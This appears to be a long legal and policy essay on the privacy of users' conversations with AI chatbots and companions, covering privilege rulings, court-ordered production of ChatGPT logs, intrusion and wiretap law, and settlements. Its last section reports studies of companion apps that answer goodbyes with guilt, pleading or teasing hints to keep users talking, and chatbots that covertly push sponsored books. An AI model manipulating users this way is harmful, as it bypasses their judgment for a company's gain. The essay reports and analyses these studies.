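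Heppner also relied on work-product protection, which covers material that people prepare for a lawsuit or trial. Unlike attorney-client privilege, it covers notes and drafts as well as communications, and it is harder to lose by sharing the material with someone else. In civil cases, though, an opponent can often overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material. Rakoff rejected Heppner's claim, holding that the protection exists to shelter lawyers' thinking and that Heppner had acted on his own.

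Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer, Gilbarco, for discrimination and retaliation. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, her relationship with her lawyer had broken down, so she was representing herself and using ChatGPT as a drafting tool. Gilbarco demanded everything about her use of AI in the case.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused Gilbarco's demand for Warner's ChatGPT material. He found the demand late and at best marginally relevant, and also held that the material was protected as work product. Gilbarco argued that Warner had given up that protection by sharing the material with ChatGPT. Patti answered that chatbots "are tools, not persons", and that Warner would lose the protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to put it in an opponent's hands.

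Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the law and the facts. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers who had not asked for his reports. The civil rules that Patti applied expressly protect documents a party prepares for litigation, whereas FBI agents had seized Heppner's papers under a warrant. But the judges also disagreed about what a chatbot is. Rakoff treated Claude as a third party with whom Heppner had shared his secrets, and Patti treated ChatGPT more like a word processor.

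Roth and Wexler think Rakoff was wrong on both kinds of protection. A federal criminal rule also protects documents that a defendant makes while preparing a defence, but Rakoff found it irrelevant because it governs what the parties must show each other before trial, not what agents seize. On attorney-client privilege, Roth and Wexler rely on *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court allowed the privilege to cover a client's talks with an accountant who helped the lawyer understand the client's affairs. In their reading, the test in such cases is whether an outsider's help was necessary, or at least highly useful, for getting legal advice, not whether the lawyer arranged it. A client who uses a chatbot to organise his story before meeting an overworked public defender might pass that test. They concede that Heppner might still have lost.

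Neither ruling binds other judges, and Roth and Wexler count only one more decision on Warner's side, from Colorado, where the point was arguably not essential to the result. Either approach will do little for an AI companion's user, because both protections cover help with legal matters. In Warner's case, the same order that kept her ChatGPT material private required her to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor.

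### Twenty million strangers' conversations

Most people whose chats have gone to opposing lawyers were not involved in the lawsuit. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train ChatGPT, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, which meant reading its responses to users.

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. The publishers then asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million, but later wanted to run its own search of the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

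OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would allow one of the largest transfers of private personal information a federal trial court had ever made. It said the publishers had conceded that at most 0.006% of the sample, or about 1,200 conversations, might help their claim of verbatim copying. In a letter to the court (2025), OpenAI compared the demand to making Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages.

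Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Wang thought three safeguards were enough to protect users' privacy: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting what the lawyers could do with the material. She also thought that conversations without any of the publishers' text could matter to OpenAI's fair use defence. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he considered only whether they were clearly wrong or contrary to law.

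The second safeguard is the weakest, because a long conversation can identify someone without containing a name. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters at *The New York Times* traced one set to a widow in Georgia. OpenAI's first attempt to remove identifying details took out too much. According to a later motion by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI produced a fuller version in January.

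In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations, bringing the total to 108 million, the figure Christakis gives. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the additional conversations as recently discovered and anonymous, and reports that the parties were to discuss privacy safeguards at a confidential settlement conference. The publishers' motion describes one dataset of 78 million, so the 88 million presumably came from more than one source.

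The same order made OpenAI hand over parts of its president Greg Brockman's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A diary has no privilege either, but Brockman's company was a party to the case and could argue about his journal. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* stresses that ChatGPT's users had no chance to defend their own words. They had to rely on OpenAI, which had its own reasons for resisting.

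Parties cannot demand privileged material, however relevant it is. No privilege covered the conversations, so the users' privacy was only one consideration to weigh against the publishers' need for evidence.

In the ruling, Stein discounted the users' privacy interests partly because they had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI. Six weeks later, Rakoff cited that remark when he explained why Heppner, who had no connection to the copyright dispute, could not expect confidentiality. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie* that June makes the remark harder to defend, but it concerned government searches and does not control what private parties can demand from each other.

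The same thing could happen in much smaller cases. Christakis warns that an opponent in a divorce, an employment dispute or a business quarrel can demand someone's chats. The opponent would know exactly whose chats they were.

### Proposals for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for "something like 'AI privilege'" in June 2025, about three weeks after Wang's preservation order. He wrote in a post that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor." He did not say there who would hold the privilege or what exceptions it would have, and his comparison leaves out the duties that lawyers and doctors owe.

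Burkett's proposal from seven years earlier was more detailed and more radical. He argued that users instinctively treat voice assistants as people, so the law should treat some of them as persons. A court would ask whether a reasonable user would form a social connection with the assistant and recoil from harming it. But Burkett saw that personhood alone would not help the user. If Alexa were a person, the user, like Jimmy Hoffa, would have confided in a guest who might talk, so Burkett also wanted a new privilege.

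Judges can recognize a privilege for conversations with an AI without making the AI a legal person. They can protect a user's words to serve the user's interests, as they protect a client's notes without giving the notebook rights. Legal personhood would also raise questions about what Alexa could own or claim, which are unrelated to keeping a user's secrets.

Roth and Wexler would start with existing law, having judges apply the *Kovel* test to chats that help a client get legal advice and work-product protection to chats that help people prepare their cases. Work-product protection would matter most to people who cannot afford a lawyer, since without it the government could read an unrepresented defendant's whole strategy before trial. If existing law proved inadequate, federal judges could create a new privilege by the method in *Jaffee*, but should do so openly. This is the most practical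 of the proposals because it needs no new theory of what a chatbot is, but it would leave most conversations with companions unprotected.

### What would a privilege cost?

A broad privilege would keep important evidence from juries. Burkett thought the loss would be small, because in 2018 he knew of only one case in which anyone had sought Alexa recordings. That is no longer true of chatbots. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) describes an 18-year-old in Virginia who was sentenced to 25 years for murder. He had asked Snapchat's chatbot about shooting people who came onto his property with hostile intent. Existing privileges do not cover conversations that further a crime or fraud, and an AI privilege could have the same exception. But it would still protect a confession to an AI companion after a killing, as attorney-client privilege protects a confession to a lawyer.

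People might also use a chatbot to hide ordinary records. A company could pass its internal discussions through an assistant and then claim they were privileged. Roth and Wexler mention this risk, and would require anyone claiming the privilege to prove that it applies.

Robbins's main objection is that every recognised privilege depends on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. Rakoff quoted this argument in *Heppner*. It describes the law too broadly, since spouses need no licence and Burkett's list of federal privileges includes trade secrets and votes. But it is a strong objection to Altman's comparison. A therapist who used patients' confessions to choose advertisements for them could expect to lose her licence, whereas no professional body can discipline OpenAI for using chats that way. Legislators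 could answer the objection by giving a privilege only to services that accept strict duties of confidentiality.

A privilege could also protect the company from scrutiny. In their motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not readily search its chat logs, while it held tens of millions of searchable conversations already stripped of identifying details. They say OpenAI was meanwhile accusing them of invading users' privacy. OpenAI has answered that these conversations came from the same data as the 20 million it had already produced. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after Wang told it to stop. If true, this would have kept some users' deleted conversations private by breaking a court order.

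If OpenAI could invoke a privilege itself, it could withhold evidence of copying, or of what its chatbot had said to a vulnerable user. The usual safeguard is to give the privilege to the client or patient, who can waive it. A user who sued OpenAI could then produce her own chats, and the company could not invoke her privilege to block them. This safeguard does not settle what should happen when the people suing took no part in the conversation. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the chats belonged to the shooter, and the victims' families want to know what OpenAI knew.

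## When is a company's own listening an unlawful intrusion?

Warrants and privileges restrain outsiders who want to see a conversation, but not the company that already has it. Against the company, an American user relies mostly on privacy tort law, which began as a complaint about newspapers, and on wiretap statutes.

In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis objected to gossip columns and "instantaneous photographs" that exposed people's domestic lives. They claimed to have found a remedy in old cases about letters and diaries. A court would stop a stranger from printing a man's private letters even if the letters had no literary value, so they reasoned that the law must be protecting something other than property. They called this the right "to be let alone", a phrase from the judge Thomas Cooley.

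American courts gradually accepted the idea. Section 652B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute, defines intrusion upon seclusion as an intentional intrusion, "physically or otherwise", on someone's solitude or private affairs, in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The defendant doesn't have to publish anything. California judges apply much the same test, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did in *Rodriguez v. Google LLC* (2024). They usually also ask whether the plaintiff reasonably expected privacy.

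### Two hidden microphones

In *Hamberger v. Eastman*, a landlord had run wires from a listening device in his tenants' bedroom to his own house next door. He pointed out that the couple had not alleged that anyone listened. New Hampshire's highest court held that they did not need to, although whether anyone listened would affect the damages. The ruling matters for chat logs because a company may store millions of conversations that no employee ever opens.

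*Dietemann v. Time, Inc.* (1971) concerned guests who were invited in under false pretences. A. A. Dietemann treated people with clay, minerals and herbs at his home in California. Two employees of *Life* magazine visited him, and one said she had a lump in her breast. While he diagnosed her, her colleague photographed him with a hidden camera, and a transmitter in her handbag sent the conversation to a car outside. The Ninth Circuit upheld an award of $1,000. It reasoned that a host takes the risk that a visitor will repeat what he hears, but not the risk that the visitor is secretly transmitting or recording it.

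In the same year, the Supreme Court decided in *White* that a government informant could do much the same thing without a warrant. Kaminski (2015), in *Robots in the Home*, treats this contrast as a general feature of American privacy law. Courts tend to assume that anyone who shares information takes the risk that the police will obtain it, but they are sometimes more sceptical of consent and less tolerant of deception when a private party obtains it. Kaminski also separates permission to be in a room from permission to record there, much as *Jardines* limited a visitor's implied licence.

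Courts do not always draw that second line. In *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), the Seventh Circuit found no invasion of privacy when a television programme sent people with hidden cameras into eye clinics as patients. Kaminski suggests that *Dietemann* may differ because the recording took place in a home. But in *Shulman v. Group W Productions* (1998), the plaintiff was lying injured beside a motorway when a nurse treating her wore a microphone for a television producer. The California Supreme Court let the plaintiff take her claim over those recordings to trial. She knew the nurse could hear her, but not that a television audience would. An AI user who expects software to process a message, and doesn't expect an employee to read it, can make a similar argument whether or not they are at home.

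### False wakes, human reviewers and training

A false wake happens when a smart speaker mistakes another sound for its wake word, such as "Alexa", and starts sending audio to the company. The best public figures come from *Garner v. Amazon*, a Seattle lawsuit over Alexa. Judge Robert Lasnik wrote in the *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2026) that a device decides whether to wake about 2.4 million times a month and wakes wrongly about once in a million decisions. The plaintiffs' evidence put the average at one to three false wakes per device per month, and about one recording in a hundred came from a false wake.

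Not every false wake captures a private conversation. Amazon argued that the recordings are too short or garbled to count as conversations. Lasnik saw some merit in that under Washington law, but he held that a court would have to examine the recordings one by one. Intent is also hard to prove, because no engineer decides to record a particular couple's quarrel. But tort law treats people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow, and a company that sells millions of these devices knows that some of them will misfire every day. When Amazon argued under the federal wiretap statute that the interceptions were unintentional, Lasnik left the question for trial, noting that Amazon had sold the devices knowing about the false wakes.

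Offensiveness probably depends on what the smart speaker records and what happens to the recording afterwards. A few seconds of someone discussing a Lexus will not shock a jury, but a longer recording from a bedroom might. Farella Braun + Martel's *A Roadmap to Litigating Privacy Claims?* describes an early ruling in the Google Assistant litigation. The judge thought a reasonable person could find such recordings highly offensive and considered them closer to secret taping than to the collection of browsing histories, although the plaintiffs had not yet said enough to show that they expected privacy. A company looks much worse if it realises that a recording was a mistake and keeps it anyway.

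Human review is plainly intentional, but the user sent the words to the company herself, so she must show that they were still private from its staff. The strength of her claim would vary by service. Someone who used Gemini after reading its warning about reviewers would struggle. If a service mentions review only in its policies, a user could argue, like the patient in *Shulman*, that she expected a smaller audience. Her claim would also depend on the subject of the conversation, because few people would be outraged to learn that a contractor had checked a recipe.

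Surveys offer some evidence of what people consider acceptable. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, in which 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information and fewer than 29% accepted its use for training. He also cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. A company could argue that the first survey measures only what people want, and a user could cite the second to argue that people who don't understand the risks haven't knowingly agreed to anything.

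Training on conversations is the hardest of these practices to fit within the tort, which mainly concerns how someone gets into another person's affairs. If the company received the words lawfully, using them to adjust a model's parameters may not be a further intrusion, because no person learns anything. *Hamberger* helps a user only in part, because the couple did not need to prove that anybody listened, but the landlord had no permission to put a microphone in the room. A model that later reproduced a user's secrets for strangers would cause a more familiar injury, though the tort of publicising private facts generally requires disclosure to the public at large. A user has the best case when the company said it would not train on her conversations but did so anyway.

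### What did the user agree to?

Consent defeats an intrusion claim, and companies usually get it through their terms of service. In *Garner*, Judge Lasnik dismissed the wiretap claims of people who had registered an Alexa device and accepted the terms. In March 2026 he also dismissed their claim under Washington's consumer protection law. Amazon had disclosed during registration that Alexa could wake by mistake. By 2019 it had also explained on its online help pages that it kept recordings from these false wakes and that people sometimes reviewed samples of what Alexa captured.

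Lasnik was willing to assume that Amazon had misled customers about some things, including whether it deleted transcripts when they deleted the audio. The owners still lost because none of them said they had tried to delete a recording, and they had no evidence that they had read the statements they called misleading. Amazon could rely on what its documents disclosed even if nobody had read them, but the owners could not complain about what the documents omitted, because they had never read them. According to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*, the owners asked Lasnik in April to restore the claim, and Amazon opposed the request in May.

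Under the *Restatement*, however, consent covers only the conduct that a person agreed to, or something substantially similar. In *Brown v. Google*, users of Chrome's private browsing mode objected to Google collecting data about the sites they visited. Google argued that they had consented. In its *Order Denying Google's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that Google had never explicitly told users that it collected data in that mode, so the judge could not find explicit consent as a matter of law. A general statement that a company collects data may not be enough if the product tells users they are browsing privately.

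In *Rodriguez v. Google*, the plaintiffs had switched off a setting called Web & App Activity, but Google kept collecting data on what they did in other companies' apps through code that the developers had built in. Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants Dismissal of Wiretapping and Contract Claims* (2022) reports that the judge rejected the contract claim partly because Google had never asked users to choose particular settings in return for anything. The wiretap claim also failed, but the privacy claims went to trial, and in September 2025 the jury found Google liable for intrusion upon seclusion and for invading privacy under California's constitution.

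The jury awarded the users $425 million. Claims Journal's *Jury Rules Google Must Pay $425 Million in Class Action Over Privacy* (2025) reports that they had sought more than $31 billion and that the jury found no malice, which ruled out punitive damages. Google says the decision misunderstands how its products work. MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg again declined to overturn the verdict, and Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September.

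If the verdict in *Rodriguez* stands, it will be the most useful precedent for chatbot users. Even if a privacy switch is too informal to create a contract, it can give users an expectation of privacy that the company violates by ignoring the switch. The data in *Rodriguez* was about app use, which is often less revealing than a conversation. A chatbot user who switched training off and never learned that clicking the thumbs-up button could undo that choice could make much the same case as Rodriguez. The company's best defence would be that its help pages mentioned the exception.

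An assistant's statements to the user may also matter. ChatGPT told Ma's interviewee that it would not store her photograph, which contradicted the company's terms. Kaminski notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has acted against companies whose designs falsely suggested that something was private. She also cites the legal scholar Christine Jolls, who found that courts disregard written agreements in some privacy cases, though *Garner* shows that users can't count on courts to do so.

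European regulators demand more. In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, five million euros. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) reports that the authority found Luka did not have users' valid, informed consent and had not clearly told them what data it collected or why. Browning adds that companions may ask probing questions to prolong a chat, which yields more data for the company. An American court might consider that when deciding whether a practice is offensive, but nobody appears to have won damages on that basis.

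### Is the provider a party or an eavesdropper?

Wiretap statutes don't require an intrusion to be highly offensive. The federal Wiretap Act forbids intentionally intercepting a communication, but it exempts a party to the conversation and anyone who has one party's consent, unless the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or tort. Lasnik had already ruled in *Garner* that Amazon is a party to the commands that people give Alexa. By the same reasoning, OpenAI does not eavesdrop when it receives what a user types into ChatGPT.

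California's Invasion of Privacy Act is stricter. Section 631 forbids outsiders to read a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved. Section 632 forbids anyone, including a participant, to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. A plaintiff can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. But California courts have generally not regarded written internet messages as "confidential" under section 632, because people know they leave a record. Spoken conversations with a companion fit section 632 better, although a user who sees a transcript appear on the screen would have difficulty arguing that the recording was secret.

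The law is less settled when one company supplies the AI and another deals with the customer. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called businesses such as Verizon and Hulu complained that Google's software had listened to and transcribed the calls. Google said it was only a tool of the businesses, like a tape recorder. The federal judge allowed the case to continue because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to improve its own AI models. Other judges in California have treated a supplier as an outsider only if it actually uses the data for itself.

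The same problem could arise with AI companions, because a small app may rent its model from a larger supplier. The user thinks she is talking to the app, but the supplier receives every word. If its contract bars the supplier from using the conversations for its own purposes, the supplier looks like the tape recorder. If the supplier is allowed to train on them, a court that follows *Ambriz* could treat it as an eavesdropper. A company that runs both the app and the model would be safer, even if it used the conversations in the same way. This difference is hard to justify as privacy policy, but it follows from a 1967 California law written for telephone calls.

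A false wake changes the analysis even for a company that runs the whole system. If an Amazon speaker wakes by mistake while a couple are talking to each other, it picks up words that nobody addressed to it, and Amazon is not a party to the conversation.

### Partners, children and guests

Amazon's terms are written to cover everyone who uses Alexa under the owner's account. Lasnik refused to bind people to a contract merely because they had used someone else's device, so he examined what each person had done.

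Judge Lasnik dismissed Michael McNealy's claim, holding that his wife had accepted the terms on behalf of them both. The couple had bought their household's first Alexa device together, and McNealy let his wife act for him on anything electronic and asked her to program features for him. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband had bought and set up their device himself. She had said she wasn't technically minded and left such things to him, but that did not prove she had authorised him to sign away her rights. Her wiretap claims can go to trial, as can those of plaintiffs in Florida and Maryland.

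Under Washington law, Tesoriero can sue only over false wakes before she joined the lawsuit in 2021. Lasnik found that she consented to later ones because she knew about them and went on living with the device. This rule is harsh on her, because she would have had to either leave her own home or persuade her husband to unplug the speaker to keep her claim over the later ones. The rule also means publicity about false wakes gradually weakens everyone's case.

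Courts in other places may bind a spouse more easily. Lasnik noted that a federal court in California had read state law as automatically making each spouse the other's agent, but he found no such presumption in Washington. This is especially awkward with an AI companion, because one partner may use it to talk about the other. If a wife talks to her companion every evening about her husband's drinking, he has agreed to nothing, but he probably has no claim either, because she is free to describe her own life to anyone and he took no part in the conversation.

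Guests have a stronger claim when the device picks up their own voices. Kaminski explains that people control how much they reveal by relying on walls, on trust and on the tendency of others to forget. A dinner guest who would lower his voice if a stranger walked in won't lower it for a speaker he hasn't noticed. Federal law may still not help him if his host is part of the conversation and has agreed to the recording, because it generally requires only one party's consent. But if the speaker activates by mistake while the host is in the kitchen, no one in the conversation has consented.

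California requires the guest's consent as well, which can put the host at legal risk. If a woman leaves a voice session running while her friend talks about a divorce, the law may treat her as making the recording herself. Christakis notes that Google advises people to ask permission before recording others in a live session with Gemini. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the user to get the consent that the company's product needs, and few people will interrupt a friend in tears to ask for it.

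Children cannot give meaningful consent, and the law protects them mainly through their parents. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's permission before collecting data from a child under 13, and to delete the data if the parent asks. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings after parents had asked it to delete them. Yoon reports in *The AI-Powered Smart Home* that Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and not to train its algorithms on the data it had unlawfully kept. The money was a civil penalty paid to the government, and a federal court approved the settlement that July.

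The ban on training may have been the more valuable part for the children. Private lawsuits seldom lead to such an order, and few parents could have discovered by themselves that Amazon had ignored a deletion request. But the statute doesn't cover a fifteen-year-old with an AI companion, and the FTC can bring only a limited number of cases. Yoon would impose a fiduciary duty on smart-home companies so that users would not have to rely on consent.

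### What is a claim worth?

Apple agreed in December 2024 to pay $95 million to settle claims that Siri had recorded people after activating by mistake, as Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) notes. Owners could claim up to $20 per device, for at most five devices. Apple denied wrongdoing.

Google also denied wrongdoing in the Google Assistant case, which Asif Kumandan and others brought in 2019. They alleged that Google's devices recorded people without a wake word, sometimes in response to sounds such as breaking glass, and that the company sent recordings to outside contractors. Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, reports that the judge approved the $68 million settlement on 13 October 2026. About 1.49 million people had filed claims. Buyers of Google devices should get roughly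 $18 to $56 each, and people whose conversations the Assistant recorded by mistake should get about $2 to $10. The lawyers receive $22.7 million plus costs.

People who bought a gadget will therefore get several times as much as the people it recorded. Before the settlement, the judge had let only the buyers sue as a class, for breach of contract and unfair competition. The buyers have much the same complaint, because they all paid for a product that allegedly did not work as promised. A privacy claim, by contrast, depends on what each person said, where they said it and who else was there.

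The same obstacle stopped a class action by Tesoriero and the other household members who had not registered an Alexa device. According to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025), they had no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person. Counting them would presumably require identifying the voices in strangers' homes. Without a class, few lawyers will take a case worth a few thousand dollars against a company that can fight it for years.

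Federal courts also require a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses recover damages for the false alerts. But the Court also listed intrusion upon seclusion among the injuries American courts have traditionally recognised, which helps users of AI companions. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit dismissed a claim by a woman whose clicks and mouse movements Microsoft had recorded on a pet-supply website, because they revealed nothing embarrassing or private. A log of someone's conversations about a miscarriage would reveal something very private.

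Many disputes never reach a judge because the terms require users to resolve them individually in private arbitration. The Supreme Court has generally upheld such clauses since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), and OpenAI's consumer terms have long contained one. Customers can sometimes put pressure on a company by filing many arbitration claims at once. Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement in 2021 after lawyers filed more than 75,000 individual demands, mostly for Echo owners, exposing it to tens of millions of dollars in filing fees. The clause also may not bind a customer's relatives. In *B.F. v. Amazon* (2021), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold children to arbitration agreements their parents had accepted.

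Even a successful lawsuit may bring each person very little. Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M* puts the class in *Rodriguez* at about 98 million people. If the lawyers' fee comes out of the award, each person would get less than $3. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld a $62 million settlement over Google's location tracking. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts* reports that the money goes to lawyers and outside organisations, with none for individual users, because sharing it among all of them would be "infeasible".

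A statute with fixed damages gives users more leverage. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint, a measurement of the voice that can identify a speaker. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A federal judge has certified a class of 1.2 million Alexa users there, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025). At $1,000 each, Amazon could owe $1.2 billion, nearly three times the *Rodriguez* verdict, though the class is about one-eightieth the size. Levine's *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (2025), in an October 2026 update, reported that the case had not settled and that mediation was due to begin on 29 October.

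## How strongly can a companion influence its user?

Intrusion law deals with what a company learns about its users, but a companion can also affect what they believe, what they buy and how long they stay. Persuasion changes someone's mind with reasons or information they can weigh. Manipulation bypasses that judgment, for example by hiding who benefits or by making someone feel guilty. Dependence means that the user has come to need the companion, even if nobody intended it. American law mostly protects persuasion as speech and can punish deceptive selling, but it has few settled rules about adults who depend on a chatbot.

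### Replies to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a companion before they close the app, which gives the company a last chance to keep them there. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps, each after only a short exchange, and classified the replies (Harvard Gazette, *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025). Across PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai, 37% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 59% at PolyBuzz to 13.5% at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellbeing, used none, so a companion can evidently work without such tactics.

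The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly assigned the kind of reply each person got. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average time stayed after goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
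|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | n/a | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
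| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as before | 3% | not tested | not tested |

Some replies used more than one tactic, and the neutral reply in the second experiment was a plainer one.

The Harvard Gazette reports that engagement after a goodbye rose by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because people who got a neutral reply sent only 0.23 further messages on average. Those who got the hint about "one more thing" sent 3.6 and stayed about 80 seconds longer. The effect is small for one evening, but someone who talks to a companion every night might encounter the tactic hundreds of times a year, and the experiments do not show whether the effect would fade with repetition.

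The hint kept people talking by making them curious, and the pushier replies made some of them angry enough to argue. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to go, and many did so politely. One participant answered a string of pleas with "You have been more than enough."

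The hint kept people in the conversation longest, but neither it nor telling them they were leaving too soon made them significantly more inclined to quit the app than a neutral goodbye did. Fear of losing customers may therefore discourage a company from having its companion beg or threaten, but it gives the company little reason to stop using the hint. Users have some defence, since HBS AI Institute reports that curiosity was less effective at keeping people when they sensed an attempt to manipulate them.

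The audit cannot show whether any company planned these replies. A company might have instructed its model to delay goodbyes or trained it on whatever kept people talking, or the model might have learned to be clingy from romantic fiction. The user's experience is the same in each case, but a law that punishes only deliberate manipulation would treat the cases differently.

### Changing minds with facts

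The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked for an average of nine minutes to one of 19 models that researchers had instructed to change the participant's mind on an issue. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. A conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short message written by the same model.

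Knowing about the listener made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the person's existing opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others with nine further details such as age, gender and party. This personal information added 0.43 points on average, and no method of using it added more than one point. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

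This is some evidence against the claim that a company can talk people into almost anything once it knows their secrets. But nine details and a short explanation are very little compared with what a user might confide over a year, and a person's view on a policy may have nothing to do with their secrets. A companion that knows its user was bereaved last week could also try to persuade them while they are grieving, and a single conversation with a stranger cannot test the effect of such timing.

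A later series of experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further.

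The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in long messages that arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Listeners were poor at telling true claims from false ones, and both kinds persuaded them about equally.

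In the same research, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had a neutral chat, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

Most of this influence had faded when the researchers contacted listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

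These results are hard to apply to companions. A companion that sends short, affectionate messages doesn't supply the many facts that made the AI so persuasive. But its user trusts it and may talk to it every day, whereas the people in these experiments were talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 study that a message can be unusually effective when it comes from someone the reader knows. They also leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

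### Steering a purchase

An adviser can also influence people by choosing what to recommend. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally. It rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books.

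Only 22% of the people who talked to that chatbot noticed any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, 15% noticed, and 40.7% still chose a sponsored book. In another version, participants received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted titles, and 55.5% chose one, not significantly fewer than without the label.

By the definitions above, the concealed version is manipulation and the labelled one is closer to persuasion. A label gives people a fair chance to discount the advice, but most people in this experiment did not discount it. The stakes were low, and people seemed content with their books. They chose to keep the books instead of taking a dollar about as often as search engine users did, and this share fell by only about five percentage points when they learned about the sponsorship. A companion that steered its user towards a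 loan or a diet pill could do far more harm but might meet more resistance.

### How companies make money from influence

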